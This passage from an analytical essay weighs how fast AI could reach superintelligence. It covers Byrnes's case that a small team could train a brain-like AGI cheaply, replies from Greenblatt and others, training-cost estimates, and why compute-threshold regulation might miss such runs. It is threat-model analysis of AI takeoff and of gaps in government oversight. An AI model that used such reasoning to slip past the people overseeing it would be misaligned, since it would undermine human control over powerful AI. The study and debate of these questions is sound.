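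The article cites Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, who thought the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years of progress in one was possible. Algorithms have been improving about threefold a year, so three years of progress would let a lab run 27 times as many AIs on the same chips. A lab that began with 10 million digital workers would have 270 million a year later, and they would be smarter. This would be much slower than the takeoff within hours or weeks that Yudkowsky had once imagined, but a government that took a year to pass a law could still miss most of it.

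Cotra thought METR's result pointed to faster progress than most outside researchers had projected. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR measured one change of pace, and the same data could fit a single step up to a new, steady rate. Her own model is also a reason for caution, because in it AI has to keep making researchers faster just to sustain the doubled rate.

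80,000 Hours divides the people who have thought most about this into two camps. One expects AI to accelerate its own research for three to twelve months, inside data centers, while daily life looks much the same. The other expects better algorithms alone to achieve little, and change to build up over five to twenty years as AI earns money for more chips and robots. Mowshowitz took METR's assessment to mean that there was no sign of a bottleneck yet, which would support the first camp's view. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the evidence that would help most to decide between the two views.

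## Could a small group still build it?

Self-improvement inside the large labs depends on data centers and many staff. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who still defends much of the basement picture, thinks a small group would need neither. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that language models are the wrong kind of program for building superintelligence. If a few people found the right kind, he thinks they could get from an obscure demonstration to superintelligence within two years, on hardware that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford.

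### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes sees the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as more or less a single learning method, repeated in about 100 million similar units, which starts out random and learns from there. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how it works, and simulations based on them can do only toy tasks. But the method exists, and as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011, it fits into the genome. It is also extremely general, since a brain that evolved on the savannah could invent farming, computers and rockets without any redesign. A person gets better at controlling a new kind of robot after a few hours of practice, without anyone adapting their brain first. Byrnes expects a future AGI to pick up new jobs in the same way.

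By his standard, an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He doesn't think language models will ever do this, whatever training or tools companies add to them. Most of his other conclusions depend on this belief, but he doesn't argue for it in the essay. He guesses that a better method will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

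Byrnes thinks this method could reach human level on about one gaming graphics card, including all the training. He estimates that it would need 1,000 times less computation than language models did in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly in that year, so his estimate comes to 2 × 10²², about a sixteenth of what GPT-3 took. At the chip price and efficiency assumed earlier for Grok 4, that would cost about $28,000. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten data-center chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten of the chips assumed earlier would take about two months, which is reasonably close for such a rough guess.

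One commenter on the essay put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times Byrnes's figure, and said it would cost about $200,000, which might fall to $30,000 in five years. Another objected that counting arithmetic operations ignores how fast a brain moves signals between its cells, and quoted an OpenAI model's estimate, which the commenter had not checked, that matching this would take 5,000 GPUs. A small company could still afford the training if Byrnes is wrong by a factor of fifteen, but not if he is wrong by a factor of 5,000.

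He also expects a small team to be enough. He estimates that once the new method first seems relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, which is at most fifteen people working for two years. By his account, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AIs take over AI research, has millions of person-years between the same two points.

The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, so it becomes useful early but, Byrnes thinks, is later limited by what people have written. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi. For a long time it would do nothing that a language model couldn't do better, so few people would pay attention. Byrnes thinks most of the work would be done by this stage,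 because an AI that could reach human understanding on its own could then keep improving with more training and a few obvious changes.

To explain why this would be fast, he uses a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = effort put into improving the AI / difficulty of improving it

In *AI 2027* the difficulty is high and rising, but the effort rises faster because AIs do a growing share of the research. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low once somebody has the right method, so the takeoff would be sharp even if the effort stayed the same. Self-improvement might shorten the last part of the takeoff. He gives a range of zero to two years for going from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, where zero means it happens in a single training run, perhaps within a week.

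The team would have little reason to sell an early version. The team would not need investors to pay for chips, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the AI than by turning it into a product. Byrnes doubts the team would use it much internally either.

### Would weaker versions come first?

Christiano's old argument applies here too. With so much money at stake, somebody would probably have found such a method already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely turn up many years after they became possible, though he mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also compares the missing method to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize.

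In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the conjecture. Byrnes was right that a well-known problem can go unsolved for a long time because nobody has had the right idea. But he had also predicted that people, not language models, would discover the new method, and that language models would be research tools like Google or a programming library. Those predictions look less secure now that AI has helped to find an idea that mathematicians had not found in more than 160 years.

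Ryan Greenblatt's reply in the comments is harder to answer. He expects researchers to have an inefficient version of the new method before a good one, and a group with a large cluster can make up for inefficiency with more chips. So he thinks somebody will use a much larger machine to train an AI that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If the first working version needed 1,000 times as much compute as Byrnes's final one, it would cost about $28 million to train, which is easily affordable for a large lab but too much for a few people in a basement.

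AlphaGo followed this course. AlphaGo Zero played far better than the version that beat Fan Hui, on much less hardware. Byrnes answers that researchers would make the easy gains in efficiency early, while the method still looked irrelevant. He also says he can't think of anything that could hold the method back for hundreds of person-years after it had started to do impressive things. That is a fair challenge, but people often discover what slows a technology down only when they try to build it.

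Greenblatt also thought researchers could combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would produce useful results sooner and at a lower level of capability. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a clever person who hears an unfamiliar phrase asks what it means instead of just repeating it. The history of Go programs offers some support for both views. DeepMind built its first strong program partly by imitating human games, then built a better one without them.

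Greenblatt estimated from the training of AlphaGo Zero that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If Byrnes's $28,000 run reached only the level of a skilled person, a superhuman AI would cost between $840,000 and $8.4 million by the same ratio. The takeoff would then be less abrupt, but a start-up could still afford the project.

Another commenter argued that the brain must contain many separate innovations, perhaps twenty, because evolution can keep a change only if it is useful at the time. On this view, an AI with half of them should already do something noticeable. A reader replied that inventors developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in place. Which comparison is better depends on whether researchers reinvent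 the brain's methods or copy them.

One commenter gave the basement scenario about a 3% chance, defined as a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s, a common data-center chip, taking AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. The commenter added that deferring to people who take the scenario more seriously might raise the estimate a little. The 3% covers only the most extreme version of Byrnes's prediction, whose range also includes a team that takes eighteen months. The same commenter gave a 10% chance that, before AI could fully automate AI research, some sudden advance would be worth at least two years of ordinary progress.

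### Will language models get there first?

If language models reach superintelligence, a better method found later won't matter much. The results of 2026 are mixed on whether they will. *Our latest work* reports that in November Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of ability. Byrnes would expect this, since he thinks a model can do very well on tests and still be unable to run a project on its own.

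But language models have done things that don't fit well with the limit he described. AI has contributed new mathematics, and dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days on a very long proof with only occasional instructions. METR credited AI with most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which is more than one would expect from a tool in the same category as a search engine. None of this is close to founding a billion-dollar company without help, but the gap has narrowed since Byrnes wrote, and he said that people would find out fairly soon who was right.

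Scott Alexander doubts that the answer matters much for how soon AGI arrives. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *T* years will probably last about as long again. The chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

t / (T + t)

Researchers invented the transformer nine years ago, so the rule gives a 3 / 12, or 25%, chance of an equally important discovery within three years. The rule uses no information about AI, and Alexander uses it only to show that people who expect a new method shouldn't assume it is decades away.

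He also expects the large labs to benefit from a new method. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, most of which went into scaling up. The labs now have the chips, and could give a promising method enough compute within months. He thinks they already have several proposals they would try if language models stopped improving.

This is a good argument against a small team keeping its lead if the new method benefits from more compute and the labs hear about it in time. Byrnes thinks neither is certain. If training costs $28,000, a lab with a billion dollars' worth of chips gains little from them until it learns what to train, but it can then run vastly more copies than the inventors can.

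### Why compute rules would miss it

Byrnes's training run would use one five-hundredth of the compute threshold for the European Union's extra duties on AI developers. A government that lowered the threshold 500-fold to cover such runs would have to watch a huge number of companies, universities and individuals. Byrnes thinks it is only marginally useful for governments to know where the giant data centers are and what they run.

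Byrnes thinks the dangerous work is researchers playing with small models and publishing what they find, and that regulating this is so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the wrong people, because researchers who want to replace those models can present themselves as allies. These researchers already describe their work with reassuring words such as "robustness" and "controllability", and he believes most of them are sincere.

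He thinks such a takeoff could be deliberately slowed only if one group were far ahead, kept its method secret and used its lead for testing. Even that, he thinks, would gain months at best. The Singularity Institute once hoped to be in a similar position.

His objection depends on his estimate of how much hardware is needed. If Greenblatt is right that the first version will need a large cluster, a compute rule would apply to the group that matters most and would fail only later, when others could repeat the work cheaply. Governments would have some time to act, though perhaps not much more than a year.

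### Carmack, Sutton and the money

Other people expect AGI to be a small program without sharing all of Byrnes's other beliefs. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, left Meta to work on AGI at his own company, Keen Technologies. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he predicted that the code for AGI would be a few tens of thousands of lines long, which one person could write. The Chrome browser, by comparison, has 20 to 30 million lines. Like Yudkowsky, Carmack argued from the size of the genome, and he put the brain's share of it at about 40 megabytes. He thought about half a dozen insights were still missing.

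Carmack pointed out that the core of GPT-3 was also only thousands of lines long. This supports his claim about code length, but OpenAI still needed a supercomputer to train GPT-3. He knew this, and described both the brain and modern AI as simple programs run at massive scale. By his count, the brain had about 500 times as many connections as the largest models of the time had parameters, though he thought a computer would need far fewer than the brain. He expected enough hardware to be fairly widely available within a decade.

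He put the chance of clear signs of AGI by 2030 at 60%, but his own chance of building it first at a couple of percent. He had raised $20 million and told his investors not to expect the breakthrough from him. If AGI is worth $1 trillion, a 2% chance of it is worth $20 billion, so the bet could make sense even though he would probably lose it.

Carmack noticed that when one large company released an image generator, the others had their own within months. He blamed "groupthink" and wanted to search where they weren't looking. But companies that copy each other so quickly could presumably copy him too, once he had something to show.

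In 2025 Keen had a robot that played a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick, according to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). Carmack thought AI researchers had become too comfortable with simulations that pause until the program acts. The robot is the sort of work Byrnes has in mind when he says that the important method may look like a toy until shortly before the end, although most research that looks like a toy is no more than that.

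Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), left Keen in July 2026 to start Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. According to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026), they want to build an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Sutton called current methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. Few other projects have set a goal so close to what Byrnes fears, but Sutton has not announced an AI that meets it.

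Some of the companies looking for new methods are much richer. The blog post *Beyond scaling* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a $1.03 billion bet against language models. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by late 2025. At the chip price and efficiency assumed earlier, Keen's $20 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat less than GPT-4's training used. LeCun's money would pay for about one and a half training runs the size of Grok 4's, and Sutskever's for about four.

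These sums suggest that many people who think ideas are the bottleneck still expect to need a lot of hardware, staff or both. They don't prove that anyone needs a billion dollars, since founders tend to take what investors offer. A team that followed Byrnes's path might not need to raise money, in which case it wouldn't appear in this comparison.

### When does an old frontier model become cheap?

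A small group could also wait for the existing method to get cheaper. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls about 10-fold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Byrnes collects three lower estimates, all around three- or fourfold a year, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). AI chips have also improved, with performance per dollar rising 49% each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

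GPT-4 is a useful example. Repeating its training exactly, at the chip price used above, would cost about $28 million. If training methods have become *g* times as efficient every year since 2022, the cost of a model with the same ability at the end of 2026 is

$28 million / g⁴

After that, the cost falls by a factor of 1.49 × *g* each year. Suppose that a serious hobbyist can spend $10,000.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Cost at the end of 2026 | When it reaches $10,000 |
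|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.8 million | Late 2031 |
| 3 | $350,000 | Spring 2029 |
| 10 | $2,800 | Mid-2026 |
| 50 | $4.50 | Early 2025 |

The last row is not credible, but it shows how quickly errors in the yearly rate compound. The third is doubtful too, because an example from Epoch AI implies a gain of only two- to fivefold a year. The open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much better on a broad test of knowledge. With a tenfold gain each year, the cost of training a model as able as Grok 4 would fall to $10,000 in late 2029. A hobbyist will therefore probably have to wait until around the end of the decade, while a start-up could already afford the run. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

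Matching GPT-4 years later is much easier than building it was in 2022. The later team knows that the goal is possible and roughly how to reach it, and it can also learn from a better model. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one, which someone must have trained first. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier language model for about 3% of the training compute.

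MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tries to measure this kind of progress by tracking the least compute used to train a model to each level of ability. It estimates that this amount falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. That rate is relevant to how soon many groups will be able to copy a dangerous model, but it doesn't show how little compute is needed to reach a new level of ability for the first time.

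Small teams may also benefit less from better methods than the largest companies do, because the gains can grow with the amount of computing used. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern transformer with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, though that is far beyond the range of these results.

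Those companies are also spending more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading language models grows 3.5-fold a year. A hobbyist with $10,000 could pay for about 1/70,000 of a $700 million training run. If the leaders' spending keeps growing at this rate, the same money will pay for about 1/245,000 of a leading run a year later. A small group using the same method as everyone else can still reach any fixed level of capability eventually, but it is very unlikely to get there first. To overtake the leaders, it would need something like the discovery Byrnes describes.

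*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. This doesn't show that training is getting cheaper at the same rate. Part of the fall comes from competition, which makes companies accept smaller profits but doesn't make training cheaper. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train. For example, a model a tenth of the size, trained on ten times as much text, takes the same number of operations to train but only a tenth as many for each word it writes.

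For the same reason, a good model running on a home computer is weak evidence that someone could have trained it there. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less. A small team can download such a model and build on it without paying for the original training run, which it could not have afforded.

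### One researcher and dozens of agents

A small group can now also get much more work done without hiring anyone. In August 2026 Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, set out to see whether Claude could write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995, but checking it by computer required rewriting it in Lean, a programming language in which every step must be explicit. Mathematicians expected this to take years. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes. They wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems.

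Peng contributed to the mathematics only by occasionally saying what to do next, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. According to Anthropic's technical account, a small team started the run, and people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. With a computer, a few people can now have something like the crowd of helpers that Yudkowsky's 1999 plan called for.

In early attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and three colleagues had built. According to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, the platform keeps all the statements in one tree, linked by their proofs, so that many agents can work on different parts at once. Coordination may be a more general limit. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI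 software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that once AI research is automated, even with millions of virtual researchers, progress could depend on how well people or AIs can divide up the work and combine the results.

The task also suited the agents unusually well. They had a published proof to follow, and Lean could immediately check whether each step was correct. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, thought the result revealed nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what this kind of checking can now do. Agents looking for a new kind of AI would have no proof to follow. They would have to run experiments and decide which results were promising, work at which models are still weaker.

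Few people worked on the project, but it relied on a large company's resources. The agents produced about six billion tokens over 11 days, or more than 6,000 a second, using an internal research model about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had trained the model and supplied the chips. According to Epoch AI, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

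An outsider could do something similar on a smaller scale. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to produce a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Three people with ordinary incomes could pay for that, but they would be renting time on Anthropic's machines, and Anthropic could refuse to serve them.

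If Byrnes is right about the hardware, agents like these could help a few people look for the method he thinks is missing, since each experiment would be cheap. They would help the large labs at least as much, because a lab has newer models and can run thousands of agents for every one an outsider can afford. A small group's best chance would be to try an idea the labs had dismissed.
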